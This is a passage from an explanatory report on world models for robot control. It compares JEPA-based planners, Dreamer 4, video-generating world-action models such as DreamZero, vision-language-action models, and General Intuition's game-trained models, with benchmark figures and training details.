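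LeCun's AMI Labs has taken this idea further. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own description of the scene. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that all five researchers list AMI as an affiliation, whereas most earlier papers by the company's staff had ties to previous employers. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported the company's $1.03 billion funding round in March.

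In one of their simulations, a four-legged "ant" has to get through a maze. The upper levels kept the ant's position but dropped most of the detail about its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. The ant succeeded 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three. When the researchers split the route into stages without giving the levels separate descriptions, it succeeded little more than half as often as with the full three-level design. When they used the top level only to measure the distance to the goal, it succeeded 22% of the time. Both the stages and the separate descriptions therefore seem to matter. More levels did not always help, since success in the maze fell to 63% with four levels, and three levels did badly on the block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train them.

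H-JEPA's results with real scenes are more preliminary. Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested it on Droid recordings by comparing its planned paths with those of the human operators, but no physical arm carried out the plans. At first the method failed completely because the encoder learned to represent the room, which is easy to predict, and left out the arm. The researchers fixed this by also training the system to infer the action taken between two moments, as an inverse dynamics model does.

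Three days after AMI released H-JEPA, Meta presented a much larger model in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The paper's models have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 6,692 hours of activity from 12 kinds of robot. French Tech Journal attributes the work to AMI, but the paper lists Meta and Canadian institutions, not AMI. Given one goal image, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials on a real Franka arm. Given written instructions for the same tasks, π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues suggest that π0.5 did poorly because words such as "lift" are rare in the Droid dataset, so its low scores may partly reflect the wording of the instructions.

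HWM scored 70% and 60% with a far smaller model, which suggests that planning at several levels may matter more than model size for this kind of task. However, the two teams used different set-ups, and nobody has yet reported results for both methods on the same robot.

The more important result in *RoboJEPA* may be that the error was predictable. Zholus and colleagues found that the model's error, *L*, followed the formula

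*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*)

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and the other letters are constants. They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the models with 4 and 8 billion. Developers of language models used similar "scaling laws" to decide how large a model was worth training, so this is real support for the comparison with ChatGPT. However, *E* is an error that more computation can't remove, and the largest models were already close to it. The researchers expect further progress to need more varied robot data, which is exactly what the field lacks.

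The RoboJEPA researchers also reduced the build-up of errors by training the model to make longer forecasts. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained to predict two steps ahead from its own output, and they raised this to ten late in RoboJEPA's training. Before the change, larger models often did no better than smaller ones at reaching around a simulated obstacle, but afterwards results improved steadily with the amount of training.

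### Practising inside the model

The Dreamer series, led by the computer scientist Danijar Hafner, trains a policy on imagined steps, as Dyna did. In the original version, the robot records its observations, its actions and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. The world model learns to predict both the next state and the reward. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses several actions in a row inside the model and learns to favour those that lead to higher predicted rewards. The robot then uses the improved policy to collect new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

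Each practice run is short, so a further part of the system, the value function, estimates the rewards that would come after it ends. Together they estimate the total

*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Once training is over, the policy needs no search. It can react in a fraction of a second because the system did the slow work in advance.

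The method had worked on real robots by 2022, when a four-legged robot in the DayDreamer project learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of real practice, with no simulator. Robot arms in the same project learned to pick up and place objects from camera images. But each robot learned only its own task in its own surroundings, and a world model trained on an hour of walking can't predict how a cup will move when a robot picks it up.

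Dreamer 4 is an attempt to train on much broader data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, including their mouse and keyboard actions. They trained the world model first, then added a policy that imitated the players and a part that predicted rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the model and never in the game itself. Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction because, in the real world, a half-trained robot can be dangerous and somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt.

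The task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, though it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. A policy built on Gemma 3, Google's model of images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. Neither it nor the other systems in the comparison ever found a diamond. So practice inside the model improved on imitation.

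Hafner and colleagues also helped Dreamer 4 with long-range planning by dividing the route to the diamond into smaller tasks, each with its own reward, and giving the policy these tasks in order. Their setting of 0.997 for *γ* partly explains why. At 20 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 55% of its value, and one a minute away counts for less than 3%.

The more promising result for robotics came when Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model achieved at least 85% of the accuracy gain it got from the full set, on both measures. It could also predict the effects of actions in parts of the game where it had seen only unlabelled video. If this holds outside *Minecraft*, ordinary video could supply most of the training data a robot's world model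 needs.

The paper contains only a small test of that idea. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on robot videos, and people could then steer the generated robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. The researchers didn't train a policy in these generated scenes or try one on a physical robot.

A later edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Dreamer 4's training to that of large language models, which also learn from a large body of human data and then improve by practicing on their own output. It says Dreamer 4's world model is accurate enough for the system to practice without new data from the real environment, but runs more slowly than the earlier ones. Hafner and colleagues still ran it at 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

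Long forecasts are a problem here too, and a policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as the controller in the *Doom* experiment did. To limit these problems, Dreamer 4's world model predicts each frame's full description rather than the correction needed to remove noise, which let small errors build up over long videos. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to earlier frames so that the model learns to handle imperfect input. During practice, a penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from the behaviour it learned from people. Even so, the model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

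### Slow planning and goals in pictures

A cup that falls off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a robot that needs 16 seconds to choose an action can't catch it. RoboJEPA's planner takes several seconds to plan several steps, even with the robot connected to a cluster of graphics processors. Planning at several levels uses less computation than searching for the whole route at once, but it still uses a lot. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November paper on reducing this computation, H-JEPA starts with between 25 and 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds.

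Assran and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by training a policy inside the world model and using the policy's actions as the planner's first proposals. The search would then start from sensible actions instead of random ones. RoboJEPA doesn't do this yet, which Zholus and colleagues list among its limitations.

Goal images are a more basic obstacle to everyday use. To make one for RoboJEPA, the researchers moved the arm through a set motion and put the object into the gripper by hand. For many household jobs, staging the finished result for a photograph would mean doing the job first. Dreamer needs rewards instead of a goal image. *Minecraft* recordings include a log of events such as finding an item, but a kitchen has no such log.

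*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a written instruction instead of the photograph. The system converts both the instruction and the predicted future into comparable lists of numbers, then chooses the action whose predicted result best matches the instruction. On a real Franka arm, it completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place sub-tasks while running on a single consumer graphics card. A system assembled from separate modules, with no world model of this kind, completed 52. Of the systems in this line of work, Grounded World Model comes closest to Mims's claim that robots can handle objects based on simple instructions. But the researchers tested the sub-tasks separately, so the result doesn't show how often the robot could complete several in a row.

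## Can a video-generating model control a robot?

Yes, robots have opened doors, scooped coffee beans and taken hats off mannequins using models that started out as video generators. The best-known of these models, NVIDIA's DreamZero, did better than ordinary policies on tasks that nobody had demonstrated, but it still failed more often than it succeeded. It also needs far more computing power. The comparisons published so far don't show that world-action models have made vision-language-action models (VLAs) obsolete.

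### What a video model already contains

Most of the planners in the previous section needed a photograph of the finished job, but a video generator can produce its own. Given a picture of a closed door and the words "open the door", it can generate a clip of a hand reaching for the handle, turning it and pushing. The clip shows the goal, the order of the steps and roughly the path of the hand. It lacks only the motor commands, which an inverse dynamics model or something similar can infer from the movement.

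A VLA starts with different knowledge. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the paper on DreamZero, gives the example of a robot that can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. Its model recognises her from web images and learned to move objects from robot data, but it can't untie a shoelace if that data never included the motion. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, cites a similar argument, that a VLA's only training signal about physics comes from robot actions. Yilun Du, who studies robot learning at Harvard's Kempner Institute, made a similar point in John's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (2026), saying, "Language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves."

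A small experiment in NVIDIA's guide shows both the appeal and the problem of using a video model to control a robot. The company gave Google's Veo 3.1 a single frame of a robot arm next to a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The arm moved smoothly towards both objects in the right order, but it didn't push the lever all the way down, and at times it seemed to pull it up. Its two-fingered gripper also turned into a hand with four fingers, so the real robot couldn't copy the movement. This was one attempt with a model that had no robot training, so it is only an illustration.

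### Generating the video first

The simpler method is to generate a video of the whole movement and then extract the actions from it. The UniPi system did this in 2023, but its developers had to train the video generator from scratch. NVIDIA's guide estimates that that training took about 19 times as much computation as DreamZero's later robot training. Robotics laboratories can now start from a free video model such as Alibaba's Wan.

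In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, including Du, further trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on 1.4 million short clips of people and robots handling objects. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Berkeley and Harvard. The training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. More than three quarters of the clips came from robot recordings. Robots usually move more slowly than people, so the researchers adjusted the clips to human speed.

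To control a robot hand, the system works as follows:

1. The video model takes a photograph and an instruction, and generates about three seconds of a human hand doing the task.
2. One program estimates the hand's pose in every frame, and another estimates depth, which gives the wrist's position in three dimensions.
3. A third program converts the finger positions into joint angles for the robot's hand.
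4. A fourth calculates how the arm's joints must turn to move the wrist along the same path, and the robot carries out the movement.

None of these steps requires action labels, so the video model can learn from any clip that clearly shows a hand or gripper at work.

The researchers tested the videos and the robots separately. For the videos, they asked outsiders to photograph scenes around them and propose tasks, such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape, and other outsiders narrowed these down to 100. Judges decided that 59% of their model's videos completed the task with plausible motion, compared with 39% of the original Wan model's. Under a stricter standard that allowed no visible errors in the physics, the figures were 44% and 21%.

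The robot results, totaled by type of test, were lower for a simple gripper than for a robot hand. π0 and OpenVLA are VLAs.

| Test | Video planner | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, standard tasks | 14 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gripper, unfamiliar objects or scenes | 13 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Robot hand | 34 of 60 | Not tested | Not tested |

The planner did about as well with unfamiliar objects and scenes as with the standard tasks. Chen and colleagues tested the two VLAs without fine-tuning them, so the VLAs' low scores may partly reflect a mismatch with the laboratory's set-up. The hand did much better on some tasks than on others. It swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts and wiped a table in eight out of ten, but opened a box in only two out of ten.

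Each plan took several minutes to generate, and the robot then carried it out without further visual feedback. If the object moved or slipped, the plan did not change. Du told John that many of the team's tasks took place in relatively static surroundings, and that the weight of objects and changing conditions were still to be explored.

The company 1X described a similar controller for its humanoid, NEO, in January 2026. A video model generates what the robot's camera should see during the task, and an inverse dynamics model turns the frames into commands. A humanoid is a sensible choice for this method. Chen and colleagues found it hard to transfer a human hand's movements to a two-fingered gripper, and Ye and colleagues suspect that human-like robots will gain the most from video of people, even though the robots' many joints make the commands harder to infer.

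### How DreamZero is trained

DreamZero predicts the video and the actions together. It also starts from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, to which the researchers added only small components for reading the robot's joint positions and handling its actions.

The robot data came from the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels. People steered it for about 500 hours in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. NVIDIA aimed for variety, whereas most robot datasets contain many repetitions of each task. Operators could record each task in at most 50 sessions, so they had to keep thinking of new tasks. A session lasted 4.4 minutes on average and contained about 42 small steps. For the Franka arm, the researchers trained a separate version on Droid, the public dataset that Meta used for V-JEPA 2-AC.

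Training repeats four steps:

1. The program cuts a recording into chunks of 1.6 seconds. For the AgiBot, each chunk has eight video frames and 48 commands.
2. It compresses the frames and mixes both the frames and the commands with random noise.
3. The model receives the noisy chunk, the clean chunks before it, the instruction and the joint positions. It predicts how to get from the noise back to the real video and commands.
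4. The program calculates a penalty for the error and adjusts the model's parameters.

The mixing and the penalty follow two short formulas:

*x*ₜ = *t* × *x* + (1 − *t*) × *ε*

penalty = ‖*u*(*x*ₜ) − (*x* − *ε*)‖²

Here *x* is the real chunk, *ε* is the noise, *t* is a number between 0 and 1, and *u* is the model's prediction. Suppose one number in a command is 0.8, the noise is −0.2 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = 0.05, and the correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1. Multiplying the prediction by 1 − *t*, or 0.75, and adding the result to the mixture gives 0.05 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, the original command.

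Video generators such as Wan learn in essentially this way, but here *x* also includes the robot's commands, so the model has to produce a video and commands that match each other.

### One control cycle

When the robot is running, there is no real chunk to recover, so the model starts with pure noise:

1. The cameras take a picture, and the system adds it to its memory of the last few seconds.
2. The model fills the next 1.6 seconds of video and commands with random numbers.
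3. It removes the noise from both in a few steps, guided by the instruction, the joint positions and the memory.
4. A filter smooths the 48 commands, and the robot begins to carry them out at 30 per second.
5. The system throws away the predicted video, puts real camera images in its place and starts again.

The last step keeps errors from building up because DreamZero starts each new prediction from real camera images. DreamZero also produces one set of commands directly, while V-JEPA 2-AC compares hundreds of possible actions.

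### Generating video at control speed

In its basic form, DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate a chunk that lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting. Ye and colleagues made it 38 times faster. The table shows the total speed-up after each change on NVIDIA's GB200 processors. The intermediate times are calculated from the speed-ups.

| Change | Total speed-up | Time per chunk |
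|---|---|---|
| Original system, on an older processor | 1× | 5.7 s |
| Splitting the work between two processors | 1.8× | 3.2 s |
| Skipping noise-removal steps that would change little | 5.4× | 1.1 s |
| More efficient code | 14.8× | 0.39 s |
| Less precise arithmetic | 16.6× | 0.34 s |
| Removing the noise in a single step | 38× | 0.15 s |

At 0.15 seconds per chunk, the system can make a new plan about seven times a second, which NVIDIA advertises as 7 Hz. The robot carries out its current commands while the model prepares the next ones. The system could make two new plans in the time a cup takes to fall off a table, although the arm might not reach the cup in time.

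The single-step version, DreamZero-Flash, needs extra training because its commands have to be ready while the video is still blurry. It learns to predict clean commands from very noisy video. In a test of clearing a table, the ordinary model completed 83% of the work with four steps and 52% with one, while Flash completed 74% with one. The nine-point drop from the four-step result suggests that the speed-up reduces performance, contrary to the paper's introduction, though with ten trials per version it could be chance.

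DreamZero needs two GB200 data-centre processors, while Ye and colleagues note that VLAs can run at more than 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards. According to NVIDIA's guide, world-action models that generate video typically take 0.59 to 0.8 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.19 seconds for π0.5. Training also takes more computation, because a video sequence is often about ten times as long as the input to a VLA. NVIDIA estimates that DreamZero's robot training took roughly 12 times as much computation as a comparable run for a small VLA, not counting the computation used to create Wan.

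The gap in running costs is closing quickly. In September, *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented a world-action model with about 6 billion parameters that generates a chunk in 0.17 seconds on one RTX 5090, a consumer card. The model is almost as fast as DreamZero-Flash, though it is less than half the size and runs on far cheaper hardware. In the tests, however, the robot paused while the model generated each new chunk.

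Another way to save time is to train a model to predict video but skip generating it when the robot is running. Fast-WAM does this. According to NVIDIA's guide, it runs several times faster than a similar model that generates video and performs nearly as well, at least in simulation.

### How well DreamZero works

NVIDIA compared DreamZero with π0.5 and with its own VLA, GR00T N1.6. It tested two versions of each VLA, one with no earlier robot training and one already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. For the AgiBot tests, NVIDIA trained both versions on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. All the tests used new surroundings and new objects.

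The scores below measure average progress through a task, so a robot that grasps an object but drops it gets partial credit.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

The VLAs without earlier robot training scored close to zero on the AgiBot. The new tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero did best at removing a hat from a mannequin, where it scored 86%, and it scored 59% for shaking hands. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them partial credit.

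The results look weaker when only completed tasks count. With the Franka arm, DreamZero completed nine of its 40 attempts at new tasks (22.5%), GR00T five of 40 (12.5%) and π0.5 three of 40 (7.5%). DreamZero did best, but the numbers are small, and a robot that fails more than three times out of four isn't useful for ironing.

Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from errors in the generated video. In one test, the robot was told to draw a line on a whiteboard, but the video showed it passing the marker from one arm to the other, and the real robot did the same. In another, the video showed the robot picking up bread before opening the oven, and the real robot got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper. This suggests that extracting commands from the video works well and that a better video model would make a better controller.

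The advantage shrank when the researchers fine-tuned all the models for particular jobs. DreamZero was about level with the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, for which the team had 33 and 40 hours of demonstrations. It was clearly better only at packing fruit, for which there were 12 hours. This fits the idea that knowledge from video matters most when demonstrations are scarce, though three jobs are too few to be sure.

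DreamZero also learned from video of another robot and of people. The researchers added 20 minutes of video from a different two-armed robot, called YAM, without any record of its commands. Average progress on nine of the new tasks rose from 38% to 55%. With 12 minutes of video of people instead, it rose to 54%. The videos showed those same nine tasks, with eight demonstrations of each, so the tasks were no longer entirely new to the model. But it had still never received commands for them, which makes the result a good sign for learning from ordinary video.

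In the opposite test, the researchers moved the AgiBot model to the YAM robot using 30 minutes of recordings that did include commands. The robot could then follow instructions to pick up objects missing from those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The half hour consisted of 55 recordings, close to the fifty demonstrations per kitchen that counted against the ChatGPT comparison earlier. But here the model learned to control a new robot from them, though both robots have two arms with similar grippers.

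### The case for VLAs

Jim Fan, one of DreamZero's project leaders, argued in spring 2026 that world-action models supersede VLAs. DreamZero's results on new tasks are good evidence for this view, and RoboArena, an outside comparison that ranks policies by their results on real robots in several laboratories, also supports it. In April, DreamZero had a rating of 1750 and π0.5 had 1622, according to NVIDIA's guide. If the ratings work as they do in chess, DreamZero would beat π0.5 in about two out of three direct comparisons. The version of DreamZero on RoboArena was trained on no robot data except Droid.

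The guide makes a more cautious prediction than Fan does. It predicts that world-action models will become the second main approach alongside VLAs, and that a hybrid will probably win in the end.

VLAs have also improved. Early versions lost some of their knowledge of language and images when developers trained them to output movements. Newer ones are still trained on images and text during robot training, and some learn actions as a kind of vocabulary. On RoboArena, π0 was rated 1475 and a version that treats actions as vocabulary was rated 1592, although both started from the same model and were trained on Droid.

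Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is probably the best counterexample to Fan's argument. It is a VLA with a separate world model that generates a picture of the next intermediate goal, such as an open drawer. The policy then works towards that goal. According to NVIDIA's guide, Physical Intelligence found that the pictures made training faster and helped the robot follow complicated instructions. Some tasks failed without them. A VLA can therefore get much of the benefit of prediction from an occasional picture, without generating video in every control cycle. But the improvement still comes from a world model, which supports part of Fan's argument.

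### Fairer comparisons

In most comparisons between the two types, the models differ in robot data, size and training. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (October 2026) identifies four ways of adding world prediction to a VLA and says researchers still lack a controlled comparison of even those four.

In *OpenWAM*, Wang and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with a VLA called StarVLA, neither of which had robot training before the tests. Fast-WAM did better in simulated tasks that resembled the training data, but StarVLA did better when the surroundings changed. The same pattern appeared when they compared their own model, OpenWAM-α, with the strongest VLAs, although those VLAs had been trained on more robot data.

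This seems to contradict DreamZero's results, where the world-action model had its advantage in new situations. The results differ partly because the tests changed different things. NVIDIA tested new motions and new places. One of the main tests in *OpenWAM*, a simulation called LIBERO-Plus, keeps the tasks the same but changes details such as the camera angle, lighting or image noise. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

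| Model | Type | Camera changes | Image noise | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | World-action model | 16.4% | 37.7% | 51.5% |
| OpenWAM-α | World-action model | 33.8% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| Being-H0.7 | World-action model | 82.0% | 93.5% | 82.1% |
| ImageWAM | World-action model | 80.8% | 93.8% | 83.1% |
| StarVLA | VLA | 52.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
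| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | 87.2% | 97.7% | 89.0% |

The best VLA performs best overall, but performance varies more among the world-action models than between the two types. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting many frames of detailed video makes a model sensitive to the camera, and that errors build up from frame to frame. ImageWAM, which predicts a single future frame, and Being-H0.7, which predicts a compressed description, both do much better. The build-up of errors can't be the whole explanation, because Fast-WAM doesn't generate video while the robot is running and has the lowest score.

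*Faster-WAM* (2026) supports the view that design matters. It uses the same video model as Fast-WAM but puts more of its capacity into the video part and less into the part that produces actions. The two do about equally well on the standard version of the test, but this design made Faster-WAM more robust to the changes in LIBERO-Plus.

OpenWAM-α did better on real robots than one would expect from the simulation. After fine-tuning, it controlled a Franka arm and completed 99 of 120 attempts at six tasks, including stacking blocks and hanging up objects. LingBot-VA, another world-action model, completed 93, and π0.5 completed 66.

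Success rates may also miss some differences, such as whether a robot knocks over glasses while picking up a cup. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that, in simulation, world-action models often made more progress with the right object and disturbed the others less. But the study compared existing models that differed in many ways, so it can't show that predicting the future caused the better behaviour.

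### Video, size or robot data?

The best evidence that video pretraining helps comes from NVIDIA's smaller experiments. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and VLAs of matching size on the same varied robot data, so neither size nor the amount of robot data can explain the difference in their scores. On easy tasks such as picking up fruit, DreamZero scored 50% with 14 billion parameters, while the VLAs scored 0% at both sizes tested.

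But the comparison doesn't isolate the video pretraining either, because DreamZero, unlike the VLAs, also keeps predicting video during robot training. The VLAs' score of zero is also suspicious, given how well they do elsewhere. The researchers think VLAs need many repetitions of each task. Training DreamZero on a more repetitive dataset of the same size lowered its score to 33%, but the paper gives no result for a VLA trained on that dataset, so it is hard to tell whether the VLAs were worse in general or only with less repetitive data.

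In *OpenWAM*, when Wang and colleagues prevented the action part of their model from using information from the video part, the model's success rate in simulation fell from about 92% to 87%. The model did no better when it finished the video before the actions, or the actions before the video, than when it produced both at the same pace. Together with Fast-WAM's results, this suggests that the benefit of video comes mostly from what the model learns by predicting it, and less from having a finished video before the robot moves.

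The effect of model size depends on the test. DreamZero's score on the easy tasks rose from 21% with 5 billion parameters to 50% with 14 billion, partly because the smaller model's videos contained more errors. In *OpenWAM*, the same increase in parameters added only 1.4 percentage points. That model had trained on 27,500 demonstrations of the simulated tasks it was tested on, so general knowledge from video mattered less. In both comparisons, the video models also differed in ways other than size.

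Robot data may matter more than the choice between the two types. Wang and colleagues gave their model 600 hours of extra training before the simulated tasks. This made little difference in familiar scenes but a large difference in unfamiliar ones, where a mixture of robot recordings and video of people worked better than robot recordings alone. They concluded that enough varied data could make up for the weaknesses of either type. Similarly, DreamZero improved from 33% to 50% when the same model was trained on more varied recordings for the same number of hours.

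## Can video games teach a robot to move?

Video games can probably help a robot find its way around, but there is little evidence yet that they can teach it to handle objects. The start-up General Intuition has shown a four-legged robot exploring an office, controlled by a model trained almost entirely on games, but has published no measurements of how well the robot did. In a separate research project, training on games raised a model's scores in several simulated robot tests, but the gain on a real arm was so small that it could be due to chance.

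### Clips with the controls attached

General Intuition gets its data from its sister company Medal, which more than 17 million people a month use to save and share gameplay clips. Medal is on track to receive three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026).

i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* puts the total footage at hundreds of millions of hours, while Sacra's profile of General Intuition cites more than a billion, a figure from CoreWeave, which supplies the company's computing power. Ten billion clips would have to average six minutes each to reach a billion hours. That is long for a highlight, so CoreWeave's figure may include other recordings.

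The clips are valuable because they come with action labels. Suppose a character faces a wall and the picture doesn't change for two seconds. The video would look the same whether the player had let go of the controls or had been pushing forward the whole time. If the label is "forward", a model can learn that walls stop movement. Labels also help when the view suddenly swings round, since the player may have turned or an explosion may have thrown the character sideways. De Witte, General Intuition's chief executive, argues that action data lets a model separate itself from its surroundings in this way, and that inferring the actions from video isn't good enough.

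Accounts differ on what the labels contain. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) describes them as a record of exactly which button a player pressed and when. Medal tells its users that the actions are "not raw key presses" but descriptions such as "Player moved forward". Both could be roughly true if Medal's software detects the key and stores only the action it triggers. That would protect anything a player types and make the data more uniform, since players assign different keys to the same move.

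For a robot, however, "turned right" is much less useful than "turned right by 20 degrees". De Witte told GamesBeat that mouse movements are especially valuable because they resemble eye movements. This suggests that the company has mouse data in some form, but it hasn't published the format.

The clips are also a biased sample, because people save their best moments. When GamesBeat raised this, de Witte called it a shallow criticism and said the company had access to all sorts of data. He also argued that it was better to start with a very large dataset and build from there. Starting that way is reasonable for a first round of training, but a robot in an office mostly does things nobody would save as a highlight, such as waiting for someone to pass.

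### From a game controller to four legs

A model trained on games takes in images of the screen and outputs the player's controls, so it is already a policy. Many four-legged robots accept commands much like a game controller's. They take three numbers, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning speed, and their own software computes how to move the legs.

Suppose a chair is slightly to the left, and the model outputs a command to walk forward while turning right. In the format used by *NitroGen*, the game-playing model, an action consists of 16 on/off buttons and four numbers between −1 and 1 for the two sticks. If the robot's top speeds are 1 metre per second forward and 90 degrees per second in a turn, the command translates as follows.

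| Decision | Game input | Command to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward | Left stick 0.6 of the way forward | 0.6 × 1 m/s = 0.6 m/s |
| Turn right | Right stick 0.5 of the way right | 0.5 × 90°/s = 45°/s |
| Don't step sideways | Left stick centred from side to side | 0 m/s |
| Nothing else | All 16 buttons off | No command |

After one second, the robot has walked 60 cm along a curve and turned 45 degrees. The model needs no information about the robot's legs. This is why General Intuition is targeting any device whose controls can be mapped to a keyboard and mouse or a game controller, as de Witte said in Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs*. He expected search and rescue drones to be the first use.

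The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the real conversion is harder because the robot sees and responds differently from a game character. Its camera may be at knee height, and it takes time to speed up and turn. If a command takes 0.3 seconds to take effect, a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 18 cm before it responds, which is enough to hit a chair.

Fine-tuning on the robot's own camera images and commands can correct for such differences. Eight minutes of recording at ten commands a second would give 4,800 examples. That may be enough to learn how quickly this robot turns, though it is very little data for learning what a chair is.

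### The robot in the office

i-SCOOP gives the fullest account of General Intuition's demonstration, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch. A large four-legged robot roamed the company's office using a single camera, with its default mode set to exploration. It occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin. On a monitor nearby, the same model was playing a game like *Fortnite*, and had been for 100 hours. To adapt the model to the robot, the company used eight minutes of real-world data, which it had collected on the street. Silicon Canals adds that the camera faced forward, that the robot had no other sensors to help it, and that people walked through the office while new objects appeared.

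Eight minutes is impressively little. NVIDIA's DreamZero needed half an hour of recordings to switch from one two-armed robot to another, though controlling two arms requires many more numbers at a time than steering, which requires only about three. Avoiding people who are moving is also harder with one camera than with a laser scanner, which measures distances directly.

But General Intuition hasn't published how many runs the robot made, how far it walked, how often it hit something or how often a person had to step in. It also hasn't published a baseline. The most useful one would be the same robot and the same eight minutes of data, with a model that had never trained on games. A model pretrained on ordinary photographs might also learn to steer around chairs, in which case training on games would explain less of the result. Silicon Canals reasonably called the demonstration "suggestive,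 not conclusive".

The robot didn't pick anything up, and none of these accounts mentions an instruction or a destination. The demonstration supports the part of Mims's claim about navigation, but if the robot was only exploring, it doesn't show whether the robot can reach a given destination.

The result was zero-shot with respect to the office but not the robot, because the model had examples from the robot and none from the office. This is consistent with De Witte's claim that the company's models can act in environments they have never seen, as long as the claim isn't taken to mean that they can control a new robot without any data from it.

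In late June, General Intuition planned to open its models to more customers by the end of summer. On September 29, Mobilegamer.biz reported that the company had opened a waitlist for partners wanting early access, so the release was still limited. According to i-SCOOP, the first customers work in games, simulation and robotics. Their planned uses include testing robots in a digital copy of a factory and sending four-legged robots into dangerous places. Neither outlet names a robotics customer or gives results from one.

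### A world model of one game

General Intuition has published far more about MIRA, its world model of the car-football game *Rocket League*. Four people can play at once, each with their own view, without a game engine. It built MIRA with Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, and the game's owner, Epic Games.

Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, describe a model with 5 billion parameters that predicts in latent space:

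*p*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ)

Here each *z* is a compressed description of all four players' views at one moment, and each *a* is the keys the four players are pressing. In practice, the model uses only a limited stretch of the past. It makes ten predictions a second, and a decoder turns each one into two frames of video per player. The whole system runs at normal speed on one NVIDIA B200 processor.

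Using all four players' keys helps because a model given only one player's keys has to predict the other three cars' movements without their players' keys. Hu and colleagues found that their four-player models predicted considerably better than single-player ones. They also found that generated frames looked plausible early in training, and that most of the remaining training went into getting the effects of the actions right. Anyone judging such a model by eye could easily conclude too soon that it was finished.

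The picture quality stayed steady for five minutes, the longest period over which the researchers measured it, and they saw some runs continue for hours without collapsing. This is good for a generated world, although a football match in a closed arena is easier to keep consistent than a house with many rooms.

MIRA is poor evidence for the value of Medal's clips because it didn't use any. A publicly available bot called Nexto drove every car in the 10,000 hours of training matches. Hu and colleagues note that this limits the data to one style of play. The data also covers only three arenas, and the game is nearly predictable once all four players' actions are known.

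Somebody has since released a smaller version of MIRA. According to the *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD*, both versions were trained only on *Rocket League*, do not transfer to anything else, and produce "plausible continuations rather than exact physics". In the small version, the effects of rare moves, such as rolling the car in mid-air, also go wrong before those of common ones. If this happens in other world models too, it is a problem for robots, because accidents are rare.

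The company has other world models that cover more than one game. i-SCOOP reports that a TechCrunch reporter tried one by walking straight into walls and could not pass through them. This was a sensible check, but only one informal test.

### Learning from other people's games

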